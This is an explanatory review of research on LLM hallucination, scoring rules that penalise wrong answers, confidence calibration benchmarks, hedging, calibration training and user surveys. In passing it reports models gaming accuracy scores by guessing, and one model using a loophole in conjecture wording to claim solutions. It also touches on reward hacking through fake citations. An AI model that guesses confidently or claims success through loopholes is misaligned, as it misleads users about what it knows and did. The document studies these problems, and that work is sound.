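*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument published in *Nature*, compared two older OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini therefore scored higher on accuracy despite giving more than three times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% against 20.2%, so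 less knowledge does not explain its lower accuracy in the first comparison.

The arithmetic shows that guessing raises a score, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing in today's chatbots comes from benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, designs and models with these scores in mind. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* adds that new scoring rules affect training directly only where a benchmark is also used as training data. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) identifies human raters' preference for confident answers as another possible cause. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) observes that Kalai and colleagues blame both missing knowledge and bad incentives without separating their effects experimentally.

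### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold *t* and stating it in the question. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with a chance *p* of being right then earns, on average,

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 3. A model that is 60% sure would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average by answering, so it should abstain. A model that is 80% sure would score 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average, so it should answer.

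| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score if 60% sure | Average score if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

(The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for *t* = 0.75, but its formula gives 3, which is the value used in the *Nature* version.) An equivalent rule gives *t* points for abstaining and none for a wrong answer, so a model earns 0.75 points for "I don't know" when *t* = 0.75.

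Error penalties are an old idea. The SAT once had them, and India's engineering entrance exam has used them too. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the instructions to the model, and doing this in existing benchmarks rather than in a few special tests of hallucination. When the penalty is hidden, a model that often declines to answer does better if the penalty is high, and one that usually guesses does better if it is low. Stating the penalty lets a single model adapt and do well in both cases.

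Threshold rules are also closely related to the Brier score. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, notes that proper scoring rules are mixtures of threshold scores. The connection is easiest to see with the scale in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), where a correct answer earns 1 − *t*, a wrong one loses *t*, and abstaining earns zero. Suppose a model answers whenever its reported confidence *p* is above the threshold. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, its score is

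½ × [*y* − (*p* − *y*)²]

or half of the outcome minus the Brier penalty. A model that is 60% sure but reports 90% would also answer at thresholds between 60% and 90%, where it loses points on average.

The extra *y* in this formula gives credit for being right, which neither the Brier score nor ECE does. A model that answered every question wrongly and reported 0% confidence each time would score perfectly on both. Kalai and colleagues use this case to argue that calibration error does not measure hallucination, by which they mean plausible, confident falsehoods. They would often prefer the model to withhold low-confidence answers, since some users ignore the warnings.

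They also tested how a stated penalty for wrong answers affects whether a simple safeguard improves scores. With the safeguard, a model answers twice and abstains if the answers are inconsistent. The models were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all since superseded. When accuracy was the only measure, the safeguard lowered all four scores, Gemini 3 Pro's from 71% to 61%. With a stated penalty of one point, it raised all four, Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.46 to 0.55. The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but still answered too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had never answered.

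### Objections to the remedy

The remedy works only if a model has a usable estimate of its chance of being right. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue in *Incentives or Ontology?* that it does not. In their view, a language model only continues patterns of text, and its probabilities reflect how common a pattern is, not whether the model knows the answer. They argue that incentives could teach it to write "I don't know" more often, but not when to do so. As evidence, they cite their own "Licensing Oracle", an external program that checks claims against a structured store of facts and blocks those that fail. They report that it prevented all false answers in their tests.

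That result shows that an external check can work where the facts are on file, but it does not show that incentives have no effect. Kalai and colleagues counter the general claim that hallucination is inevitable by pointing out that a program never hallucinates if it answers from a fixed database and otherwise says "I don't know". Such a program is far from a general chatbot, so it matters more whether real models have any information about their own errors. Many tests have found that they do, since their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better than chance. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also reports that this confidence influences whether models abstain.

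Using the information at a stated threshold is harder. Moon reports that when GPT-4o was told to abstain below 10% confidence in that study's multiple-choice test, it abstained on 47% of questions. With four options, even a blind guess is right 25% of the time, so GPT-4o should have answered every question. The wording of the instruction also mattered. A prompt that worked for GPT-4o had so little effect on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, that the researchers tried 20 paraphrases to find one that worked.

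Moon tested the proposal of Kalai and colleagues on 12 versions of small open models. At a threshold of *t* = 0.75, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the higher threshold made the models abstain slightly less. Even when Moon told the models the probability that their answer was correct, their decisions hardly changed with the threshold. A high abstention rate is therefore weak evidence that a model is following the rule.

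These models have three to eight billion parameters, and the larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the threshold. A developer can also apply the threshold outside the model, with software that blocks any answer whose confidence is too low. Moon found that this worked better than the "I abstain" line at *t* = 0.5 if the confidence had been calibrated on similar questions. But when the confidence was calibrated on one trivia set and used on another, this method did worse at *t* = 0.75 than never answering. Developers can also train models directly on such scoring rules.

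Others question whether anyone will adopt the remedy. Wei Xing, an assistant professor writing on ScienceAlert, argues that users want confident answers to any question and that checking confidence takes more computation than guessing. If so, a company could lose customers by adopting the remedy. Kalai and colleagues accept that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. The right threshold also depends on the use, since a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up load limit for an elevator. Stating a threshold makes a test fair, but it does not determine which threshold a chatbot should use when nobody has stated one.

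### How a calibrated model can state falsehoods

Kalai and colleagues also prove that calibration does not prevent false statements. A model is calibrated in this sense if the probabilities it gives to pieces of text match how often such text occurs. The proof concerns pretrained models, which have learned to imitate a large body of text but have not yet been trained as chatbots.

The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* constructs a model that is perfectly calibrated but still gives wrong answers. The model memorizes every answer in its training data. When asked for a birthday it has not seen, it sometimes abstains, as often as the training text would, and otherwise picks one of the 365 dates at random. It is calibrated because each date has a probability of 1/365 and is right that often, which also means that the dates it names are wrong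 364 times out of 365.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this happens using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data indicates how many facts are missing from it. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a calibrated pretrained model should state a false birthday at least about 20% of the time, even if its training data contain no errors. Capitals of countries appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. How often a fact appears does not explain every error, though. Books and articles are also mentioned repeatedly, but models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store titles.

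A chatbot can avoid these errors by saying "I don't know" more often than the phrase appears in its training text. It then loses calibration in this technical sense, and Kalai and colleagues consider this loss desirable. The confidence it states to users can still be well calibrated.

### Deciding whether an answer is correct

Every score described here depends on marking each answer right or wrong, and those marks may be mistaken. When Meyer and colleagues checked by hand the answers marked wrong for two models, they found that automatic grading had rejected "Hazell" because the answer key listed "James Hazell". The key also listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors instead of eight. After they corrected such cases and dropped a disputed question, accuracy rose from 86% to 91% for one model and from 88% to 92% for the other. A correct answer given with 95% confidence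 adds 0.0025 to the Brier total, but 0.9025 if it is marked wrong, so a few grading errors can make a model look overconfident.

Long answers are harder to score because they contain many claims. If a reply makes five claims, each with an independent 90% chance of being correct, the chance that all five are correct is 59%. At *t* = 0.75, a model graded on the whole reply should abstain, while one graded claim by claim should make all five claims. Grading by claim also encourages padding. Ten easy true claims and one serious error earn 10 − 3 = 7 points, while five true claims with no errors earn 5. Neither method gives credit for a useful hedge such as "I would guess". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard defining confidence and correctness for open-ended answers as an unsolved problem.

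Meyer and colleagues tried scoring short biographies claim by claim. They had DeepSeek Flash write five claims about each of 20 people and give its confidence in each claim. A second model checked the claims against Wikipedia and marked 20 as contradicted, but the researchers overturned 15 of those verdicts. The final count was 83 supported claims, with an average confidence of 92%, and five contradicted claims, with an average confidence of 83%. The researchers left the other 12 out of the score because Wikipedia did not settle them.

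## Tests of whether models' stated confidence matches their accuracy

To test verbalized confidence, researchers ask a model questions with known answers, have it state how likely each of its answers is to be correct, and compare those probabilities with how often the answers are correct. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google this way. All 15 models now have successors. The paper's benchmark, ConfidenceBench, came out in July 2026.

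### ConfidenceBench

The benchmark has 200 multiple-choice questions, 50 in each of four categories. Spatial questions ask, for example, where a marble is after someone puts it into a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug upside down on a table. Mathematics questions are calculations in which one rounding error leads to a plausible wrong option. Word-lookup questions ask for things like the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel. "Unknowable" questions are about details that only a witness could know, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The researchers keep the questions private to keep them out of training data.

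Each model answered every question three times, giving a letter from A to D and its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. The researchers ranked the models by Brier score, where 0 is perfect. Guessing at random among four options and reporting 25% confidence scores 0.1875 on average. A refusal or an unreadable reply counted as such a guess.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | Brier score from always stating average accuracy |
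|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 (standard effort) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.096 | 0.214 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 | 0.247 |

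The paper's main finding is that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. The evidence for ranking the top two models is weak because both had a Brier score of 0.103, with Claude Opus 4.6 ahead only in later decimal places, and each model's score varied by about 0.01 between runs. The Brier score also reflects discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates its correct answers from its incorrect ones. GPT-5 had the best expected calibration error (ECE).

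The last column of the table, which is calculated from the accuracy figures, is better evidence that accuracy and good confidence are separate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were right about equally often. Sonnet's stated confidence earned a much better score than it would have got by giving its average accuracy as its confidence every time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro would have scored at least as well that way. Five of the 15 models scored worse than the random guesser's 0.1875, even though all five were right more than half the time.

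The human comparison is a single volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. This person had the lowest ECE of anyone in the test, but one person says little about people in general. (The volunteer's scores on the four kinds of question average 66%, which does not match the overall 70.5% in the paper.)

The better models were underconfident on the unknowable questions. They tended to report 25% confidence but were right considerably more often, so the questions were apparently easier to guess than their name suggests. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on the spatial and word-lookup questions. Nearly all its confidence figures were either close to 25% or above 80%.

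### How difficulty changes the result

Whether a model is overconfident depends partly on how hard the questions are. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 and registered their plan in advance. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic problems from the law school admission test but underconfident on science trivia and SAT reading questions. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect.

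Those question sets differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers also built one in which only the difficulty changes. They gave a model a person's sex and an age the person had already reached, then asked it to guess the age at death and state the chance that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual chance. The model's average confidence was 34.2% for the one-year margin, where the actual chance was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year margin, where the actual chance was 92.0%.

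This happens when models' stated confidence falls too little on hard questions and rises too little on easy ones. An average overconfidence of nine points therefore depends on the mix of questions as well as on the models, and adding easy questions would reduce it.

The five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were much better calibrated on the lifespan questions than the six ordinary chat models, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150. They also used a finer scale, with 61% of their figures being multiples of five, compared with 91% for the chat models.

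### One hundred conjectures

All these questions had known answers. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested confidence on unsolved problems. In August 2026 they had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses calculus to study curved shapes. They asked it to choose conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, and to state the chance for each. Instances of the model then worked on the list until 1 September, with web search and software for calculations. The proof checker Lean verified the solutions.

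Eight of the 100 problems had already been solved before the model stated its chances, and three others were not clear true-or-false questions. In two more, the model used a loophole in the wording, such as a missing condition, to answer the question as written but not as mathematicians had meant it. For the remaining 87 problems, the average stated chance was 0.617, which would mean about 54 solutions, but the model solved nine.

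The paper sorts the 87 problems into five bands by stated chance, which is enough to rebuild its calibration error:

| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated | Share solved | Gap | Problems × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 | 0.477 | 20.0 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 | 0.568 | 10.8 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 | 0.548 | 9.3 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 | 0.450 | 3.6 |
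| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 | 0.900 | 0.9 |

The last column adds up to 44.6, and dividing by 87 gives an ECE of 0.513. Because the model was overconfident in every band, the ECE equals the average stated chance minus the share of problems solved. The Brier score was 0.351, which is worse than the 0.25 that stating 0.5 for every problem would have scored.

The AUROC, which depends only on the order of the stated chances, was still 0.714, well above the 0.5 expected from a random ranking. Pairing each of the nine solved problems with each of the 78 unsolved ones gives 702 pairs, and the solved problem had the higher stated chance in about 71% of them, counting ties as half. The table shows the same tendency, with the model solving about 5% of the problems in the two lowest bands, 18% in the next and 38% in the one after that.

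If we divide every stated chance by six, a number we could only have chosen after seeing the results, the order stays the same, so the AUROC is still 0.714. But the average falls to about 0.10, and the ECE for the same five groups falls to 0.065. A mathematician could therefore have used the original numbers to decide which problem to try first, but not to predict how many would be solved.

The model's stated chances were high partly because it treated a promising reduction as nearly a proof. For example, it stated a 90% chance for a problem that reduced to a set of inequalities it could not settle.

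The choice of problems limits both results. The model picked them itself and kept only those with a stated chance of at least 0.5, so the study has no data on lower chances. This selection also tends to favor problems whose chances the model overestimated, so the same model may be less overconfident on problems that someone else picks. The later exclusions matter less. With all 100 problems and 13 solutions included, the ECE is 0.494 and the AUROC is 0.709.

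The ranking result is weaker than the shortfall of 45 solutions, which none of the following limitations could explain. Five of the nine solutions came from two groups of related problems that shared an argument. When Khaitan and colleagues took these groups into account, the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes the 0.5 expected by chance. Eight of the nine solutions were also for problems among the 50 lesser-known ones on the list. The researchers do not specify how much effort went into each problem. If the model worked longer on the problems it had rated highly, that extra work would account for part of the ranking result.

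### Whether hedges match a model's consistency

Chatbots usually express doubt in words, and words are harder to score than percentages. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed a measure that compares how sure an answer sounds with how consistently the model gives it:

faithfulness = 1 − average over all claims of |decisiveness − consistency|

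Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would assign to a claim from its wording alone. Another language model estimated it, and its estimates broadly agreed with a survey of how people read phrases such as "highly likely". Consistency is the share of 20 new answers to the same question that do not contradict the claim.

Suppose a model answers that someone was born on March 22, 1958, and only six of the 20 fresh answers agree, so consistency is 0.3. If the model states the date without hedging, decisiveness is 1. The gap between the two is 0.7, so faithfulness is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If the model instead writes "I think it was March 22, 1958, but I'm not sure" and a reader takes that as 40% confidence, decisiveness falls to 0.4 and faithfulness rises to 0.9. Hedging on a consistent answer also lowers the score.

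To score a whole test, the researchers give equal weight to each level of consistency, so that a model does not score well merely because most of its answers were consistent. A model whose answers always sound certain therefore scores about 0.5, as does one that hedges at random.

In 2024, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three Gemini models all scored between 0.52 and 0.57 when simply asked a question. They never hedged, even when their repeated answers conflicted. Asking them to express uncertainty raised the scores slightly. The best results were 0.70 for Gemini Ultra and 0.63 for GPT-4, both on questions about obscure people and works. The models then hedged, but often on answers they gave consistently.

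This score does not depend on whether the answer is correct, so a model that gives the same wrong date 20 times and states it as a fact counts as perfectly faithful.

### Whether a model's hedges have a stable meaning

One objection to the 2024 result is that it depends on interpreting hedges as a person would. A model might use "perhaps" for answers it gives 90% of the time, and a user or developer could learn this odd usage if the model always followed it. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this possibility with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. For each hedge, they calculated the average consistency of the sentences in which a model used it.

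These averages were fairly stable within one set of questions, predicting the consistency of new sentences with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. When the researchers applied averages from one set to another, the error grew for every model, rising from 0.11 to 0.26 for GPT-5. The averages for different hedges were also close, so a model's "probably" and "possibly" indicated nearly the same consistency.

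The order of the hedges seemed more stable. For most models, a hedge that marked more consistent answers on one set tended to do so on others. However, Liu and Cohan had counted the absence of a hedge as one of the markers. When they removed it, the rank correlation between sets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Much of the apparent order came from the difference between hedging and not hedging, so whether a model hedges is more informative to a reader than which hedge it uses.

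Larger models used hedges more consistently across sets but did not separate the hedges from one another more clearly. Telling the models in the prompt that they were good at sensing their own uncertainty pushed the averages even closer together.

A simpler explanation would be that models cannot turn numbers into words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested that step separately in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*. They gave nine models 100 simulated estimates of a risk, such as the chance of a flood or of cancer. Each model chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the forecast was. A score of 1 means that a model used every phrase and that stronger phrases always went with higher numbers.

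GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood, and its choices were close to published probability ranges for the same phrases. It scored only 0.37 for the certainty of the forecast, and no model exceeded 0.40. All nine models relied on middle-of-the-range phrases such as "somewhat certain" and "somewhat uncertain". They did no better when the prompt stated the key figures, which they otherwise had to work out from the 100 estimates, so the difficulty is in choosing the phrase.

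The low scores are partly a result of the scoring method. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues measured certainty by the spread of the estimates instead of by the parameter they had used to generate them, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. The penalty for unused phrases is also debatable. Even the widest simulated forecast had a standard deviation of about seven percentage points, so a model had little reason to choose "completely uncertain". That does not explain why the models also avoided the confident phrases for the narrowest forecasts.

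### Training models to state their confidence

Developers can train a model to state confidence levels that better match its accuracy. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) did this by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on selected examples. They asked the model each question ten times and counted how many answers agreed. They then found how often answers with that much agreement were correct, and trained the model to state that percentage. For example, if answers with 90% agreement are right 60% of the time, the model learns to state about 60% confidence.

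The training questions came from datasets on academic subjects (MMLU-Pro), school mathematics (GSM8K) and trivia (TriviaQA). The researchers tested GPT-4.1 mini on new questions from these datasets and on questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medicine (MetaMedQA) and law (LegalBench).

| Test questions | In training? | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
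| MMLU-Pro | Yes | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| GSM8K | Yes | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| TriviaQA | Yes | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| TruthfulQA | No | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| MetaMedQA | No | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| LegalBench | No | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Calibration error fell almost to zero on familiar kinds of question. On new kinds, it fell only moderately for medical and legal questions and rose for questions about misconceptions. Discrimination, or how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, improved on all kinds of question, but less on the new ones. Accuracy hardly changed, so the gains came from changes in stated confidence, not better answers.

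Steyvers and colleagues also showed the model two questions and asked which one it was more likely to answer correctly. Training on confidence percentages did not improve these comparisons, and training on comparisons did not improve the percentages. Training on both gave GPT-4.1 mini better percentages on all three new sets than training on percentages alone. The percentages of Llama 3.1 70B, the other model they trained, also improved, but its comparisons were worse than after training on comparisons alone.

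Fine-tuning can also improve how models word their uncertainty. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) took a model's own answers, inserted hedges that matched their consistency, and trained the model on the edited answers. The faithfulness of OLMo 2 13B, an open model, rose from 0.52 to 0.78 on the kind of question used in training and to about the same level on two other sets of factual questions. Its accuracy fell slightly.

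This method needs no correct answers, but Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that the trained model can still be confidently wrong. Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini to state its consistency, both with and without converting it to accuracy. Discrimination was about as good without the conversion, but the ECE was 0.23 to 0.40 even on familiar kinds of question, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 with the conversion. A model can therefore report its consistency faithfully and still be badly overconfident.

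On the questions about obscure people and works, the main version of the trained OLMo 2 labeled 54% of its answers "impossible" or "almost impossible". If a user asks who directed a film and the model replies that it is almost impossible that a certain person did, the user has not really received an answer, and it would be clearer for the model to abstain.

#### Rewards for calibration

Another approach is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Developers often base the reward only on whether an answer is correct. A method called RLCR also subtracts the Brier penalty, so a correct answer with 90% confidence gets a reward of 0.99. A wrong answer gets −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.01 at 10%.

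Training a model to state calibrated confidence is difficult because the model learns only from the confidence values it produces. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that, before this training, three small open models stated confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of their answers. Low values were therefore seldom tried and seldom rewarded. They also proved that the push towards or away from a value shrinks in proportion to how rarely the model produces it. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39% lower on a hard mathematics set than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 10% lower.

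Wang and colleagues therefore add a round of fine-tuning first, called CalibSFT. They have the model answer each question 50 times, then set each answer's target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 100% if the answer is correct, or 0% if it is wrong. If the model succeeds 60% of the time, correct answers get a target of 80% and wrong ones 30%, so the average target across all its answers is 60%. The training data contain equally many examples of each confidence value, so the model learns to state low ones too. It learns the reasoning only from correct answers.

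They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on eight mathematics sets and eight sets of other tasks, such as trivia and reading comprehension:

| Training | ECE, mathematics | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| RLCR | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
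| CalibSFT only | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

The combination did best on every measure, and adding CalibSFT also helped four other reward methods. Some of the benefit carried over to other tasks, but the error on those tasks was still twice as large as in mathematics. Rewarding correct answers alone worsened calibration on the other tasks.

The format of the stated confidence also affected calibration. With the combined training, a model limited to "low", "medium" or "high" had an ECE of 0.16 in mathematics, compared with 0.09 for one that could give any whole percentage.

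### Prompts and answer keys

All of these results depend on the prompt as well as the model. ConfidenceBench's prompt defined 25 as random guessing, which may be one reason so many answers to the unknowable questions had a stated confidence of exactly 25. ffrench-Constant and colleagues acknowledge that the figures may partly reflect how models follow instructions. In the 2024 tests by Yona and colleagues, one added instruction raised Gemini Ultra's faithfulness from 0.54 to 0.70 on the questions about obscure people and works. Adding a few worked examples to the instruction lowered it to 0.53, while the same examples raised GPT-4's faithfulness from 0.58 to 0.63.

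Most chatbot users do not ask for a confidence percentage. A good score on a test that asks for one shows that the model can give useful confidence estimates, but not that it does so in ordinary answers.

Strict answer formats can also exclude the replies that would interest a user most. Michael and colleagues left out 54 replies that said things like "maybe" or "I'm not sure" because they had no rule for scoring them. They also kept only the questions to which every model gave a usable reply, which left 86 of 230 law school logic problems.

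The questions are mostly multiple-choice problems, short facts and calculations, because a computer can mark those. It is largely unknown whether a model's confidence is as reliable for a long explanation or a piece of medical advice. Training results give some reason for doubt, since calibration got worse even from one kind of checkable question to another. Testing without answer keys also takes a lot of work. Confirming the solutions in the conjecture study required specialists in the field and about 13,000 lines of Lean code, and the result was nine successes from a single model.

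## Surveys and interviews on how people read expressions of confidence

A calibrated "85%" is of little use if the user misunderstands it. In October 2026, Warren and colleagues at the University of Copenhagen and Meta published interviews with eight chatbot users and a survey of 1,000 more about how they judge whether an answer is right.

### What users take a percentage to mean

The interviews took place in March 2025 and lasted an hour each. The participants lived in the United States, were between 16 and 29 years old, and used AI daily or weekly. They looked at mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about the side effects of a medication. The chatbot's confidence appeared as a high or low label, as a percentage (85% or 30%), as a label that opened to give more detail, or in the wording of the answer, such as "reliable sources agree".

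All eight wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what confidence meant, and several changed their interpretation during the interview. Suppose a reply makes 20 claims and carries the mark "85% confident". The readings lead to quite different expectations:

| What the user thinks 85% is | What the user would then expect |
|---|---|
| The chance that the answer is right | About 15 of every 100 such answers are wrong, possibly including this one |
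| The share of the answer that is right | Three of the 20 claims are wrong |
| The share of the answer drawn from its source | Three claims come from somewhere else, and the source itself may be wrong |
| A sign that the chatbot has checked the answer | There is little left to check |

A 23-year-old participant said that she would not need to check a very confident answer because the chatbot would already have done so ("you double-checked, you verified"). Warren and colleagues warn that users who think this way will probably check too little.

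Most participants preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact. Others found percentages vague because nothing explained how the chatbot had arrived at them. One participant said that for a question about his own health he would want the figure to be 100%, though a system that reported its confidence accurately could rarely give that figure.

The participants found it confusing but acceptable when a low-confidence answer turned out to be right. They thought it was much worse when a high-confidence answer turned out to be wrong, and one said he would probably stop using AI if that happened. Even a well-calibrated chatbot will sometimes make such errors.

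A sample of eight young people can show that these readings exist, but not how common each one is. The larger survey had no question about what a percentage means, so it cannot show how common they are either.

### How people say they check answers

The polling company YouGov ran the survey in May 2025. The 1,000 respondents were US adults who used at least one of nine popular AI systems every month. The sample was designed to match the adult population by gender, age, race and education.

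Almost all participants (94.7%) said they verified the chatbot's answers some of the time, while 39 said they never did and 14 said they always did. The most common methods were searching online for more information, reviewing the sources the chatbot gave, and seeing what other people had written about the topic. Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common.

When asked why they double-checked, 58.5% said they wanted to be sure for their own sake, 52.2% said they wanted to be sure before passing the information on, and 38.9% said the subject was important or high-stakes. Knowing when a chatbot was not confident was important to 79% of people for health advice, 77% for legal matters and 72% for financial planning, but to 59% for everyday questions such as recipes and 42% for role-playing and games.

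On average, respondents agreed only weakly with "I often double-check AI responses for accuracy" (3.41 on a scale from 1 to 5) and with a statement that they only fact-check information that seems obviously false (3.12). Checking only what seems obviously false is a poor strategy when wrong answers are usually as fluent as right ones.

The consumer organization Which? commissioned a survey of 4,189 UK adults in September 2025. About half (51%) said they used AI to search the web, and 47% of those users trusted the information to a "great" or "reasonable" extent. Among frequent users the figure was 65%. A single survey cannot establish whether people use AI more because they trust it or come to trust it by using it. A third of respondents (34%) believed that AI draws on authoritative sources. Nineteen percent said they always or often relied on AI for medical advice and 12% for legal advice,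 while 17% said they relied on it for financial advice.

The two surveys cannot be compared directly, since the American one excluded anyone who used AI less than once a month. Both also rely on self-report. Asking people is the best way to learn what they want from a chatbot, what they believe about it and whether they trust it. It is less reliable for learning how often they check answers, because they may forget or want to sound careful. In the American survey, 81% said they had received false or inaccurate answers in the previous 30 days, but they could only count the errors they had noticed. The survey also found that 95.4% were at least somewhat confident that they could judge an answer's accuracy, but it did not test whether they could.

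People's predictions of their own behavior are even weaker evidence. The participant who expected to rely on the chatbot's own checking also said she would click on a source, but probably not if she were in a rush. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people often didn't open source links. In the team's own experiment, confidence marks had only small effects on how people rated an answer, although users say they want them.

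### How widely readers differ over probability words

Psychologists have studied for decades how people read words such as "likely" and "probably". In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* (2026), Kucharski, an epidemiologist, describes an online quiz in which more than 5,000 people gave a percentage for each of 19 phrases. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated the middle answer for each phrase and the range that remains after leaving out the lowest and highest tenth of answers:

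| Phrase | Middle answer | Range of the middle 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% | 90–99% |
| Highly likely | 90% | 75–95% |
| Likely | 75% | 60–85% |
| Probable | 75% | 60–85% |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25–80% |
| About even | 50% | 50% |
| Might happen | 40% | 15–60% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 5–30% |
| Almost no chance | 2% | 1–10% |

"Likely" and "probable" mean nearly the same thing, but one reader may take either word to mean 60% and another 85%. If a chatbot writes that a plant is "probably" safe for cats, the first reader expects it to be wrong four times in ten and the second about one time in seven. Readers agree much more on phrases for very high or very low probabilities, and disagree most about phrases such as "might happen" and "realistic possibility". According to Kucharski, British intelligence reports officially use "realistic possibility" for a chance of 40–50%,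 but the typical quiz-taker put it at 60%.

The people who took the quiz were highly educated and mostly native English speakers from the UK and the US. They are probably more used to such phrases than the average chatbot user, so the general public may well disagree more about what the phrases mean.

The CIA's *Def of Estimative Expressions* reports a similar pattern in an older survey, answered by 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. They broadly agreed on what "likely" and "probable" mean, but not on "possible", "might" or "we believe". The policy officers consistently gave lower numbers than the analysts did. Across the studies that Ulmer and colleagues review, people have used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%.

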